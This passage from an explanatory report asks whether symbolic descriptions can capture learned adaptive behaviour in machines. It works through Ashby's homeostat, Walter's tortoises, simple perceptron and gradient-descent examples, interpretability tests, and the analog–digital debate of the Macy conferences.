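# Can symbolic descriptions capture learned adaptive behaviour in machines?

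## What would it mean to capture a machine's adaptive behaviour in symbols?

An adaptive machine changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings to keep some condition steady or improve some score. Researchers have built electronic adaptive machines since the 1940s, and the neural networks behind present-day chatbots and image-recognition software are also examples. Designers supply a procedure for adjustment rather than specifying the desired behaviour step by step, and the machine arrives at its behaviour by running that procedure. There is a long-standing dispute over whether anyone can write the behaviour down afterwards as a program, a formula or a theory, or whether the running machine is the only adequate account of what it does. The answer depends heavily on the meanings of "adaptive", "symbolic" and "capture".

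### Adaptive behaviour

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who built one of the first adaptive machines, the homeostat, gave an early and exact definition of adaptive behaviour. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) proposed that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps an organism's "essential variables", such as body temperature or blood sugar, within physiological limits. In his example, an inexperienced kitten may paw at an open fire and burn itself, or sit too far away and stay cold. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and retreats when it flares up, so its skin stays moderately warm. Ashby rejected the more obvious definition, that an animal adapts when it responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly", he argued, could only mean whatever the experimenter thought the animal ought to do.

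Most machines have no life to preserve, so their standard has to come from elsewhere. The lecture notes for Monash University's *Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis* point out that adaptation always implies a norm, and that for artificial systems the norm is usually a task, so a change is adaptive if it lets the system complete a goal. This is rather close to the definition Ashby rejected, since an experimenter normally picks the goal. But his objection has less force for machines, because the designer generally has to state the goal as a quantity the machine can measure, and other people can then inspect it.

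Ashby also noticed that people use the word "adaptation" for two different processes. A species develops the mechanism for shivering over many generations, and an individual animal, born with that mechanism, uses it in the cold. A neural network has both processes too. Training develops the mechanism, and ordinary use runs it, usually without changing it further.

### Units, weights and training

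A neural network is a mathematical function composed of many small, similar parts, called units or neurons. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function that often acts as a threshold. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to units further along. The weights determine how strongly one unit influences another. Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that a network's architecture (how many units it has and how they connect) defines a family of possible functions, and that a particular set of weights picks out one of them.

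A network might consist of a single unit with two inputs, x and y, each with a weight of 0.6. The unit fires, or outputs a 1, when 0.6x + 0.6y exceeds 1, and outputs a 0 otherwise. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the total is 0 when both are 0, 0.6 when only one is 1, and 1.2 when both are 1. The unit therefore fires only when x and y are both 1, which logicians write as "x AND y".

The unit can learn the value 0.6 from examples, so nobody needs to choose it. Suppose that both weights start at 0 and that a trainer repeatedly presents the four cases with the correct output for each. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the trainer adds 0.2 to the weight of every input that was 1. If it fires when it shouldn't, the trainer subtracts 0.2 from those weights instead. The unit gets the case (1, 1) wrong three times, which raises both weights to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, and it makes no errors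 after that. This is a simplified form of the rule that Frank Rosenblatt devised in the late 1950s for his perceptron, an early learning machine.

Larger networks use a more refined procedure of the same general kind. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much; the list of all these values is called the gradient. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic version in one line:

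θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a complete working example, trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python. The model has the same basic design as ChatGPT and learns from about 32,000 personal names to predict the next character of a name. It has 4,192 adjustable numbers, or parameters, nearly all of which can be thought of as weights. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss falls from about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. The parameters then stay fixed, and the program produces new names such as "kamon" and "karai". Commercial language models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need much more engineering, but Karpathy maintains that none of it changes the core algorithm.

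The 200 lines contain the *learning rule*, the procedure that changes the system's internal settings during training, but not the *learned mechanism*, the internal process that produces the behaviour once training has fixed those settings. Names often begin with a consonant, and "q" tends to come before "u", but neither fact is written in the program. Karpathy writes that the model has no explicit rules for such things and that "it learns a probability distribution that happens to reflect them".

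In principle, one could derive the learned mechanism from the learning rule by reasoning alone. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about the process is hidden, since experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient. They see the obstacle as complexity and reject the word "opacity". Stein and Raidl do speak of "learning opacity", but they mean that researchers with full access to the process still do not understand why training takes the course it does. One reason they give is that the outcome can depend heavily on the initial weights.

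Even the two-input unit shows this dependence. If its weights start at 0.5 and 0 instead of 0 and 0, with the same rule and the same four training cases, they reach 0.9 and 0.4 after two corrections, and the errors stop. This unit also computes "x AND y" on inputs of 0 and 1. But when x = 0.9 and y = 0.7, the unit with equal weights has a total of 0.96 and does not fire, while the other has a total of 1.09 and fires. Someone who knew only the rule and the training cases could not say which of these mechanisms had resulted. They would also need to know the starting weights and do the sums, which for a large network amounts to running the training again.

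People wrote the learning rule in symbols, so most of the dispute about symbolic description concerns the learned mechanism.

### What counts as symbolic

The word "symbolic" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean a program of discrete rules, such as "if x and y, then fire", in which every condition either holds or does not. It can also mean a set of equations or inequalities, such as 0.6x + 0.6y > 1, whose symbols also have fixed meanings but whose variables may take any value in a range. People often use the word more loosely, for any account in words, code or algebra that is short enough for a person to hold in mind and reason with.

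The rule "x AND y" no longer describes the unit's behaviour once the inputs can take values other than 0 and 1. With x = 1 and y = 0.7, the total is 1.02 and the unit fires. With x = 0.9 and y = 0.7, the total is 0.96 and it does not. To apply the rule here, we have to decide which values count as true. If 0.7 counts as true, then so does 0.9, and the unit should fire both times; if 0.7 counts as false, it should not fire either time.

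Separate cut-offs for x and y do not help. Only x differs between the two cases, so x would have to count as true at 1 and false at 0.9, and therefore false at 0.7. But the unit also fires when x = 0.7 and y = 1. A long enough list of further rules, such as "or if x is above 0.95 and y is above 0.72", will approximate the unit as closely as desired, but no finite list will match it exactly, whereas the one-line formula does.

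Every trained network already has an exact description in equations, which consists of the formula for each unit with the weights filled in. That description is also a program, since a computer executes it. So if "symbolic" just means "stated in equations or code", the answer to this report's question is trivially yes. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that one can compute anything from this complete description, yet nobody they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

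According to Lillicrap and Kording, compactness is missing. Three rules are enough for a player never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but no comparably short set is known for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. They also suggest that a good intermediate language for networks would let a programmer write a strong Go player or image recogniser directly, without training one. This is a demanding standard, and some behaviours may have no description much shorter than the machine that produces them. A less ambitious aim is to leave out detail deliberately. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training that deals mainly in aggregate quantities, because a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world.

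### The working model

The alternative to all these descriptions is the machine itself. *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (Asaro, 2006), a study of the electronic "brains" of the 1940s, contrasts abstract theoretical models with working models, which are physical, so people can manipulate them and experiment on them. A working model may also do things that its designer neither intended nor expected. The formula 0.6x + 0.6y > 1 is a theoretical model of the two-input unit. A working model of the same unit could be built from two dials and a relay that closes when the combined current passes a certain level. Its builder may discover things that the formula leaves out, such as what happens when the parts warm up.

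Computer simulations fall somewhere in between. *Exploring Minds* (Greif, 2019) cites the philosopher Stephan Hartmann's broad definition of a simulation as the imitation of one process by another. In the narrower sense that matters for this debate, a simulation is a computer's step-by-step calculation of what a theoretical model implies. Asaro notes that people who run simulations tend to regard the physical computer as a source of error, while builders of working models make use of the physical device. A trained network is hard to classify because it consists of calculations, like a simulation, but need not imitate any other process. Researchers can also probe it, damage it and observe its behaviour, so for the question of capture it belongs with the working models.

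Whether a working model is a better account than a description depends on its purpose. Asaro quotes a later text in which Ashby lists four possible models of a cat's brain: an exact anatomical copy in wax, a jelly that vibrates as the brain does when struck, a biochemical soup that reacts to drugs in the same way, and a computer that gives the same responses to sounds. Each matches the brain in one respect and is useless in the others. The most accurate model would be another cat's brain, but it would be just as hard to study as the original.

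### Tests of capture

If a description can be right in one respect and wrong in another, anyone who claims to have captured a machine's behaviour has to specify in which respect. Prediction is the easiest to check, by testing whether the description gives the correct output for inputs that weren't used to write it. New inputs matter because, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues, an explanation of a neural network needs to show how it generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new data. The rule "x AND y" passes this test for inputs of 0 and 1 but fails it for graded inputs.

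A description may also aim to identify the process by which the machine reaches its output. If it succeeds, it is *faithful*. A table with four rows, one for each combination of 0 and 1, would reproduce the unit's behaviour on those inputs perfectly, but it would not be faithful, because the unit adds and compares rather than looking up its output.

A description may also let us predict the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to the machine's internals. Suppose someone raises the weight on x from 0.6 to 1.1. The formula implies that the unit will now fire when x alone is 1. The rule "x AND y" contains no weights, so we cannot use it to predict the effect of the change.

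A description can predict a unit's output perfectly and still fail the other tests. Take the formula 3x + 3y > 5. Dividing both sides by 5 gives the original formula, 0.6x + 0.6y > 1, so the two agree on every possible input, graded or otherwise. Suppose an engineer believes that the unit has weights of 3 and a threshold of 5, and adds 0.5 to the weight on x. The engineer expects the unit not to fire when only x is 1, because 3.5 is less than 5. But the actual weight has gone from 0.6 to 1.1, which is above the actual threshold of 1, so the unit fires.

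The opposite failure is also possible. A person might know that the unit adds weighted inputs and compares the total with 1, and that raising a weight makes it fire more easily, but know only that each weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7. This person understands the process and can predict the direction of an intervention's effect, but can't tell whether the unit will fire at (0.9, 0.7).

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal parts, apply tests of this sort to real models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models that the company trained with most of their weights forced to zero. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The researchers propose that the model stores the type of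 the opening mark and copies it at the end, and they traced this process to a few connections. The task still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and it failed when they deleted those connections. Correct outputs alone could not have shown that the model uses this process, since it might pick the right mark by another method.

OpenAI found other behaviours harder to explain completely, such as how a model keeps track of a variable's type. Its partial explanations of these behaviours still helped to predict what the model would do.

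## What did the first adaptive machines show that equations did not?

In November 1946, while Ashby was planning a machine that would adapt, the mathematician Alan Turing advised him to "do your experiments on the ACE, instead of building a special machine" (Turing, 1946). The ACE was an early digital computer that Turing was working on at the National Physical Laboratory in London. His reason, quoted in *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018), was that with suitable instructions in its memory, the ACE could in theory model any other machine without changes to its design. It could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them, as Ashby had described.

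Ashby built his machine anyway. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, dates the first notebook entry about it to 19 November 1946, at about the time Turing wrote. Ashby demonstrated the finished machine, the homeostat, in 1948. According to an Archives Hub catalogue summary of a later letter, he told Turing that the homeostat existed and that he thought the ACE could imitate it. The two men therefore agreed that a program could reproduce the machine's behaviour. Turing's plan would also have meant waiting, because even a pilot version of the ACE ran no program until 1950, as Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) point out in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*. But Ashby and his fellow builders saw their machines as more than substitutes for computers that were not yet available.

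### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat's four identical units from military surplus parts. Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top, which carried a wire needle that dipped into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough set up a voltage along it, so the unit sent out no current when the needle was at the centre, and more current the further the needle swung to either side. As *Design for a Brain* explains, each unit's current went to coils beside the magnets of the other three units and to a coil beside its own. The currents turned the magnets, and each magnet's movement changed the currents acting on all four.

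Each current passed through two controls on its way to a coil. One set the current's direction and the other set the fraction that got through, so the machine had 32 controls in all. With some combinations of settings, the needles came to rest at the centre and returned there after a push. With others, a small push grew until the needles swung all the way out.

So far this is ordinary feedback, as in a thermostat, and a person has to find the good settings. Ashby then gave each unit a rotary switch that could take over from the hand controls. The switch had 25 positions, each with fixed settings that Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. When a needle swung more than about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped to the next position every two or three seconds until the needle came back inside the limit. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625,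 combinations.

Ashby called the resulting property ultrastability. A stable system returns to its resting point after a disturbance, while an ultrastable system also changes its own connections until it becomes stable. He compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would make the roll worse only until the deviation set off its switches, which would change the connections until one eventually levelled the plane.

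In neural network terms, the stepping rule is the learning rule, and the circuit left when the switches stop is the learned mechanism. Ilcic's *Máquinas que simulan máquinas* quotes a 1949 article in which Ashby stressed that the machine finds its own arrangement of feedback, and that the designer only gave it plenty of variety to choose from.

### Two needles on paper

A homeostat with only two needles and one switch is simple enough to work through by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be the angles of the needles from the centre, and suppose that

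dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂

dx₂/dt = 2x₁ − x₂

where dx₁/dt is the speed of needle 1 and dx₂/dt the speed of needle 2. The terms −x₁ and −x₂ pull each needle back towards the centre. The terms with a 2 mean that each needle also pushes the other towards its own side. A shorter way to write the pair is dx/dt = Ax, where A is the table of coefficients [[−1, 2], [2, −1]]. Ashby's equations for the full machine have the same form, with four angles and sixteen coefficients.

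Adding the two equations gives d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = x₁ + x₂, so the sum of the angles grows exponentially. If someone pushes needle 1 out by 10° and lets go, both needles reach 45° after about 2.2 units of time.

Suppose that only needle 2 has a switch. It now steps, and the new position happens to reverse the current from needle 1, so the second equation becomes

dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − x₂

and A becomes [[−1, 2], [−2, −1]]. Needle 2 still pushes needle 1 towards its own side, but needle 1 now pushes needle 2 the opposite way. The quantity x₁² + x₂² measures how far the system is from rest. Its rate of change is 2x₁(−x₁ + 2x₂) + 2x₂(−2x₁ − x₂). The terms containing x₁x₂ cancel and leave −2(x₁² + x₂²), which is negative unless both needles are already at the centre. The needles therefore swing to and fro by smaller and smaller amounts, and three units of time later both are within 3° of the centre. Needle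 2 stays inside its limit, so the switch does not move again.

The switch received no information about which coefficient was at fault. If the new coefficient had been 3 instead of −2, the needles would have run away again and the switch would have stepped again. With the other three coefficients unchanged, any value below 0.5 makes the system stable, so if the switch offered values spread evenly between −2 and 2, five in every eight would work.

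### How long the search takes

*Design for a Brain* shows that the search takes 1/p trials on average when a proportion p of the settings is stable and each trial is independent. For the two needles, that is 8/5, or 1.6 trials. Ashby's recordings of the real machine are similar. He reversed a connection in a single unit by hand, and the first new setting restored stability. He reversed it again, and three settings failed before a fourth worked.

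A machine that has to cope with many environments at once takes much longer to find a stable setting. Ashby supposed that any given setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a particular environment, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it is stable in all N environments is then one in 10ᴺ. If the search takes one second for one environment, it takes 100 seconds for three and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

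Ashby extended the argument to the number of parts, since many environments amount to one large environment with many variables. He asked whether a homeostat of a hundred units could adapt. He knew of no formula for the chance that a large random system is stable, so he filled square tables with random whole numbers between −9 and 9 and worked out which tables described stable systems. The work grew roughly as the fifth power of the table's width, so he tested only small ones. He wrote that the results "prove little", but they suggested that large systems put together at random are seldom stable. He concluded that an enlarged homeostat would have practically no chance of adapting.

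The equations showed that the homeostat's method fails with a hundred units. Nobody would have guessed this from watching Ashby's demonstrations, in which the four-unit machine settled after a few trials.

Ashby listed other weaknesses. The homeostat loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another, and it never improves gradually, because a setting either holds or does not. It also needs a suitable delay between trials. In the two-needle example, after the good setting arrives, needle 1 swings out to about 48° before turning back. If needle 1 had its own switch that reacted at once, the switch would discard a combination that was about to succeed.

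Ashby's remedy for the long search was to loosen the connections between the machine's parts. If parts affect one another only some of the time, each can adapt without undoing the others' adaptations. A learner driver who can barely keep a car straight will veer towards the pavement when changing gear, but a practised driver can change gear without disturbing the steering. Ashby needed a bigger machine to test this idea.

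### Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, wanted to know how much behaviour he could get from very few parts. In the late 1940s he built small three-wheeled robots with a shell on top, which became known as tortoises. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it. A light sensor turned with the wheel, so that it always pointed in the direction of steering. According to Boden, in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, each robot had in effect only two neurons, and the level of light controlled the motors as follows:

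| Light | Drive motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed |
| Moderate | Full speed | Off |
| Strong | Full speed | Half speed |

In the dark, the front wheel keeps turning, so the tortoise wanders in loops while its sensor sweeps the room. When the sensor detects a moderate light, steering stops and the tortoise drives straight towards it. Close to the lamp, the strong light starts the steering again and the tortoise veers off. When it bumps into something, the shell closes a switch that makes the tortoise back away.

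Walter reported that the tortoise did not get stuck between two equally bright lamps but went to one and then perhaps to the other. He also reported that it returned to its hutch to recharge when its batteries ran low. In front of a mirror, it approached its reflection, touched the glass, backed away and approached again, and two tortoises would circle each other in the same way. Walter called the mirror behaviour self-recognition and the circling mutual recognition.

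Walter had not planned these behaviours. In a passage that Asaro quotes, he explained that he had fitted a small lamp only to show when the steering motor was running. Once someone has seen the behaviours, though, they are easy to derive from the table. A tortoise that sees its own lamp in a mirror stops steering, which turns the lamp off. Without that light, it starts steering again, which turns the lamp back on. No part of the circuit represents the tortoise itself, so the table and the lamp's wiring together describe what happens better than "self-recognition" does.

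The basic tortoise follows fixed rules and does not learn. Walter also built a learning circuit called CORA, modelled on Pavlov's experiments with dogs, and connected it to a tortoise. If a whistle repeatedly sounded just before a flash of light, the tortoise learned to approach at the whistle alone. Boden adds that in a manuscript of about 1961 Walter analysed the tortoise's route past an obstacle to a light as the result of four reflexes, some of which took priority over others. His analysis is a short symbolic description in the ordinary sense.

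### DAMS

Ashby's bigger machine was the dispersive and multistable system, or DAMS. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering (2011) tells the story of Ashby, Walter and other British pioneers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Asaro draws on Pickering's research to describe what went wrong with DAMS.

Ashby had worked out the homeostat's equations before he designed its hardware, but he began DAMS hoping for a general kind of performance, without knowing in any detail how the machine would behave. He found he needed a clearer idea of which variables it was supposed to keep within limits. The device was large and hard to construct, and he had little money for it. When it ran, he could not make sense of the patterns it produced. After nearly seven years he gave up, and he left most of the episode out of his publications. He may not have lost faith in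 the idea altogether, since *Personal Notes*, an index to his journal, lists a decision to make a DAMS Mark II some time after February 1957.

Complexity may not fully explain the failure, because Ashby might have got further with more funding. Still, DAMS poses a problem for the view that a running machine is an adequate account of itself. Ashby did not understand what it did, even though he had designed it, had the circuit in front of him, and could intervene wherever he liked.

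Predicting where the homeostat's switches will stop requires a calculation or a trial run. Once they have stopped, their four positions identify the learned mechanism completely. Anyone with Ashby's table of settings can look up the coefficients, put them into the equations and calculate how the needles will respond to a push.

### What building added

Asaro defends the working models of the 1940s, but he concedes that, from a purely theoretical point of view, the homeostat proved nothing that someone could not have shown mathematically on paper.

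A short argument on paper can show that an ultrastable system keeps changing its settings until it reaches one that holds, but working out a particular run is much more laborious. Ashby believed that no general formula could solve the homeostat's equations, because the coefficients jump whenever a switch moves. He also pointed out that the equations and the list of switch settings determine the behaviour uniquely, so anyone could calculate it step by step to any accuracy. In 1948, running the homeostat was a quick way to get the answer. Computers have since removed that advantage, and Asaro agrees that for many purposes they eventually made simulation more attractive than building machines.

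The builders had other reasons. The historian Roberto Cordeschi uses "synthetic method" to mean building a system on stated principles and studying how it behaves, instead of taking a natural system apart. This method can provide a proof of sufficiency. If a device made of magnets and relays adapts, then adaptation does not require living tissue. Asaro considers this argument fairly weak, but important at a time when many people doubted that any mechanism could adapt. It is weak because it leaves open how animals adapt. The homeostat made it plausible that random search could produce adaptation, but gave no evidence that brains contain anything like a rotary switch.

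In principle, a proof on paper would have served as well as the machine, provided that the equations described something that could exist. Part of the machine's value was in testing that condition. Ashby introduced the homeostat as an "objective and independent test of the reasoning", and a physical device can expose a hidden assumption, such as that friction is negligible or that the relays close cleanly.

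Ashby also used the homeostat to imitate an experiment by the neurobiologist Roger Sperry, who had cut and reconnected muscles in a monkey's arm so that they moved it in the opposite direction. The monkey soon learned to control the arm again. Ashby reversed a current in the homeostat, which made the needle run away until the switch stepped and stability returned. In other trials he pushed a needle by hand as a "punishment" for certain movements. These experiments show a resemblance in outward behaviour, and Ashby chose the comparisons himself.

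He thought of a more interesting experiment only after he had finished the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, the switches stepped, and the needles settled under new settings. When he lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

Asaro offers this as an example of what a material device makes possible. The original equations contained no fibre, but the appendix to *Design for a Brain* shows how to add one. If two needles must move together, x₂ always equals x₁, and their combined motion depends on the sum of the coefficients that link them. With only two needles, the joined pair is stable if the four coefficients sum to less than zero. For the table [[−1, 2], [−2, −1]], the sum is −2, so the pair would stay stable with a fibre.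 For [[−1, 4], [−1, −1]], the separate needles settle, but the sum is 1, so the joined pair is unstable. The machine prompted the question, but one line of algebra predicts the kind of failure that Ashby observed.

Walter's lamp did something similar. A simulation of the tortoise would have reproduced the mirror effect only if the programmer had thought to include the lamp, its connection to the steering motor and a mirror. Simulations can also surprise people, but only through the consequences of what the programmer put in.

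Ashby did not draw a sharp line between devices and programs. In a 1962 essay that Asaro quotes, he recommended models "whether in hardware or by computation" as a way of finding out what a proposed mechanism would do. His example was the idea that each nerve impulse crossing a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, makes the next crossing easier. He wrote that nobody could assess this idea for fifty years because nobody could deduce how such a system would behave in the long run. This is a good argument for running models, and it supports both Turing's advice and Ashby's decision to ignore it.

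The same essay gives vividness as a reason for building machines. Ashby thought that abstract statements about machines tend to be "thin, unconvincing", whereas a model in action prompts viewers to think of further consequences. The homeostat made an impression. According to Haug, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, called the idea of ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". The tortoises drew crowds at the Festival of Britain in 1951, but according to Boden, scientists generally dismissed them as toys for nearly thirty years. A vivid demonstration can also make a theory look better supported than it is. Asaro admits that in Ashby's book it is often hard to tell the empirical arguments from the illustrations.

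None of this makes a working model truer than a set of equations. After listing his four models of a cat's brain, Ashby concluded that there is "no such thing as the true model" of something so complex, and that a model should above all be useful. By that standard, the homeostat and its equations were both useful models of one feature of brains.

Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist whose 1984 book *Vehicles* describes imaginary robots much like Walter's, gave a different reason for building machines. He argued that inventing a mechanism that produces a behaviour is easier than working out an unknown one by watching it, and called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. An observer who saw only the tortoise's movements might well credit it with curiosity and a sense of self, and would struggle to work out the three rows of the table. Ilcic similarly argues that a very simple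 system can behave in such a complicated way that nobody can reconstruct it from its behaviour.

Braitenberg's law, that inventing a machine is easier than analysing one, holds best when the inventor chooses the mechanism. Walter knew why his tortoise turned towards a lamp because he had wired it to do so. Ashby chose the range of possible circuits in the homeostat and used switches to select among them, but he could still inspect the machine to see which circuit had been selected. The designers of a neural network have invented only a way to obtain a mechanism, so the harder work of analysing that mechanism remains.

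### Turing and Ashby on the wrong sides

Greif compares the work of Turing and Ashby and finds that they do not fit into opposing "symbolic" and "embodied" schools. In the symbolic school, where Turing would supposedly belong, thinking consists of formal operations on symbols, and the physical machine that carries them out hardly matters. In the embodied school, where Ashby would supposedly belong, intelligence depends on a body and its interaction with its surroundings. Greif's finding counts against reading the 1946 letter as the start of a quarrel between the two schools.

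Turing preferred formal, computational models and Ashby preferred material ones, although Ashby's also began with mathematics. But Greif considers Turing's most substantial contribution outside computer science to be a theory of how patterns form in living things, such as the stripes on an animal's coat. Ashby paid little attention to the organic basis of the adaptive behaviour he modelled.

Greif traces much of the difference between Ashby and Turing to the biology each drew on. Ashby followed Darwin. His machine generates random variations and keeps those that suit its environment. Turing drew on the biologist D'Arcy Thompson, who held that physical and mathematical laws limit the forms an organism can take, whether or not those forms are useful to it. This also helps explain why the environment is an active part of Ashby's models, while in Turing's it is mostly a source of input.

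Turing's designs for learning machines blur the division further. Copeland and Proudfoot describe a 1948 report in which he proposed networks of simple two-state units, connected largely at random, which a trainer could organise by interfering with the connections. Another of his designs starts with an incomplete table of instructions. The machine fills each gap it reaches with a random 0 or 1 and marks the entry as tentative. A "pain" signal from the trainer cancels all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Like the homeostat, this design uses random trial and selection, but it works with discrete symbols.

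Turing wanted to program both the networks and their training into a computer, as he had advised Ashby to do with the homeostat, but he never got far. Copeland and Proudfoot credit Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark of MIT with the first computer simulation of a small neural network, in 1954.

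## Does it matter whether the model is analog or digital?

If Ashby had followed Turing's advice to program the ACE rather than build a machine, his model would have represented each needle's angle as a string of digits. In the homeostat, the needles were physical and their angles could take any value within their range. Computers of the 1940s were likewise either digital or analog. Analog machines represent a number by a continuously varying physical quantity, and digital machines by discrete states, such as 0 and 1. If digits always lose something that adaptive behaviour depends on, no program could capture an adaptive machine, and the case for building working models would be much stronger.

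### Two ways to calculate

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book based partly on lectures from 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann (1966) describes analog calculation as finding a physical process that has the same equations as the one you are interested in, and observing it. A wind tunnel does this for an aircraft. The engineer scales down the aircraft and must also lower the speed of sound by cooling the air. This works only if the effect under study does not depend on temperature, so the engineer needs to know a good deal about the equations beforehand.

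Sometimes no single process matches the whole problem, but several processes each match a part of it. Dividing the problem far enough leads to devices that each perform a single operation of arithmetic. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture by von Neumann, describes a device that multiplies two electric currents. The currents produce a rotation, which other parts turn back into a current. The result is never exactly the product, because random fluctuations in the device, or noise, add a small unknown amount.

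Digital machines have errors too. The product of two ten-digit numbers can have twenty digits, and a machine that holds only ten has to round off the rest. Von Neumann therefore thought the difference between the two kinds of machine was one of degree. In 1948, an analog machine could easily achieve a precision of one part in a thousand. One part in 100,000 was very difficult, and one in a million was impossible. A digital machine needs one more decimal place for each tenfold improvement in precision, and going from ten places to eleven makes it only about 10% larger.

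Von Neumann also pointed out that digital parts are physically analog. A relay or a vacuum tube responds continuously to some inputs and acts as a switch only under suitable conditions. He proposed calling a part "all-or-none" if it acts as a switch under the conditions in which the larger machine normally uses it.

Living things mix the analog and digital principles. In von Neumann's example, a nerve signals blood pressure through a series of digital pulses, each of which either occurs or does not. The pulses make muscles contract, the contraction changes the flow of blood, which is analog, and the resulting pressure acts on the nerve again.

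Even the nerve's part of this loop is both analog and digital, because its pulses are discrete but their frequency varies smoothly with the stimulus. Epp (1993), in *The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind*, quotes von Neumann's later observation that this frequency rises with the intensity of the stimulus. If a nerve fires 60 times a second at a certain pressure and one pulse goes missing, the count is 59 and the reading hardly changes. A digital computer would store 60 as the binary number 111100, and an error in the first digit would turn it into 011100, which is 28.

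### The Macy dispute

Between 1946 and 1953, the Macy Conferences brought together mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists to discuss feedback in machines and living things. The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard opened the seventh conference, in March 1950, with a paper arguing that the nervous system is more analog than digital. He was challenging an influential 1943 theory by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who were both in the room. They had argued that neurons are logic gates, much like the two-input unit that computes "x AND y".

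Gerard had said much the same at the first conference. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, the debate in 1950 was animated but frustrated many participants, and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked for a clearer distinction between the two terms.

*Alan Turing and Neural Computation* identifies three distinctions that the speakers conflated. The first is between discrete and continuous variables. The second is between two kinds of computer, one that manipulates strings of digits and one that mostly integrates continuous signals. The third is between two ways of coding information, as numerals or as a quantity that rises and falls with the thing it represents. Nerve pulses are digital in the first sense, but a firing rate that follows blood pressure is analog in the third. Ashby's homeostat was mixed even in the first sense, since its needles moved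 continuously and its switches moved in steps.

Pitts told the meeting that the terms analog and digital "are not logical opposites", because people had defined them independently, and that there was a third possibility between them. Piccinini and Bahar (2013) later defended a similar position in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*. They argue that the brain computes in its own way, because analog computers need continuous signals, digital computers need strings of digits, and the evidence from neuroscience fits neither.

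Kline (2019) recounts in *Inventing an analog past and a digital future in computing* that "analog" and "digital" had become established as a pair in the United States by 1950, and that engineers ignored the objection that the terms were vague and not opposites. Much of the Macy debate concerned what brains are, which is a separate question from whether a digital machine can reproduce what an analog one does. The argument that it can is fairly simple.

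### Simulation and its conditions

A number with finitely many digits can approximate any continuous quantity as closely as we like. A computer can also approximate continuous change by taking small steps. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, so that dx/dt = −x. After one unit of time, its value is 0.3679 to four decimal places. A computer that takes ten steps, subtracting a tenth of the current value at each, gets 0.3487. With a hundred steps it gets 0.3660, and with a thousand, 0.3677. The same method works for the homeostat's equations and others like them. Epp accepts this, writing that anything we can model mathematically, even a gust of wind, can be modelled in binary digits.

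"Anything we can model mathematically" is an important restriction, because someone has to know the equations first, whereas the original device runs even if nobody knows them. A simulation lacks any influence that its programmer left out, as with the lamp on Walter's tortoise. Analog computers have the same limitation. Epp describes an analog set-up as a physical implementation of a mathematical description of another system, so its builder needs to know the laws that govern both.

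The amount of computation also has to be practical. In the example above, each further correct digit takes about ten times as many steps, although better methods need far fewer. Von Neumann described realistic problems that begin with about a hundred numbers and end with about ten, but produce ten billion numbers along the way. He expected a computer to do in half an hour what twenty people with desk calculators would do in two or three years. Some simulations still require too much computation, but more become practical as computers improve.

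The remaining condition is precision, and here the argument seems to run into trouble with chaotic systems, in which small differences grow rapidly.

### A chaotic example

We can repeatedly replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). This rule is completely known and takes almost no computation. The table below shows the results of applying it to two starting values that differ by one part in three thousand.

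| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 13 | 0.988 | 0.500 |

By step 12, the first run is no longer useful for predicting the second. The difference between them roughly doubles at each step, so one more correct decimal place in the starting value extends the prediction by only three or four steps. A machine that rounds to ten places can no longer follow the true sequence after about thirty steps, even if it starts from exactly the right number.

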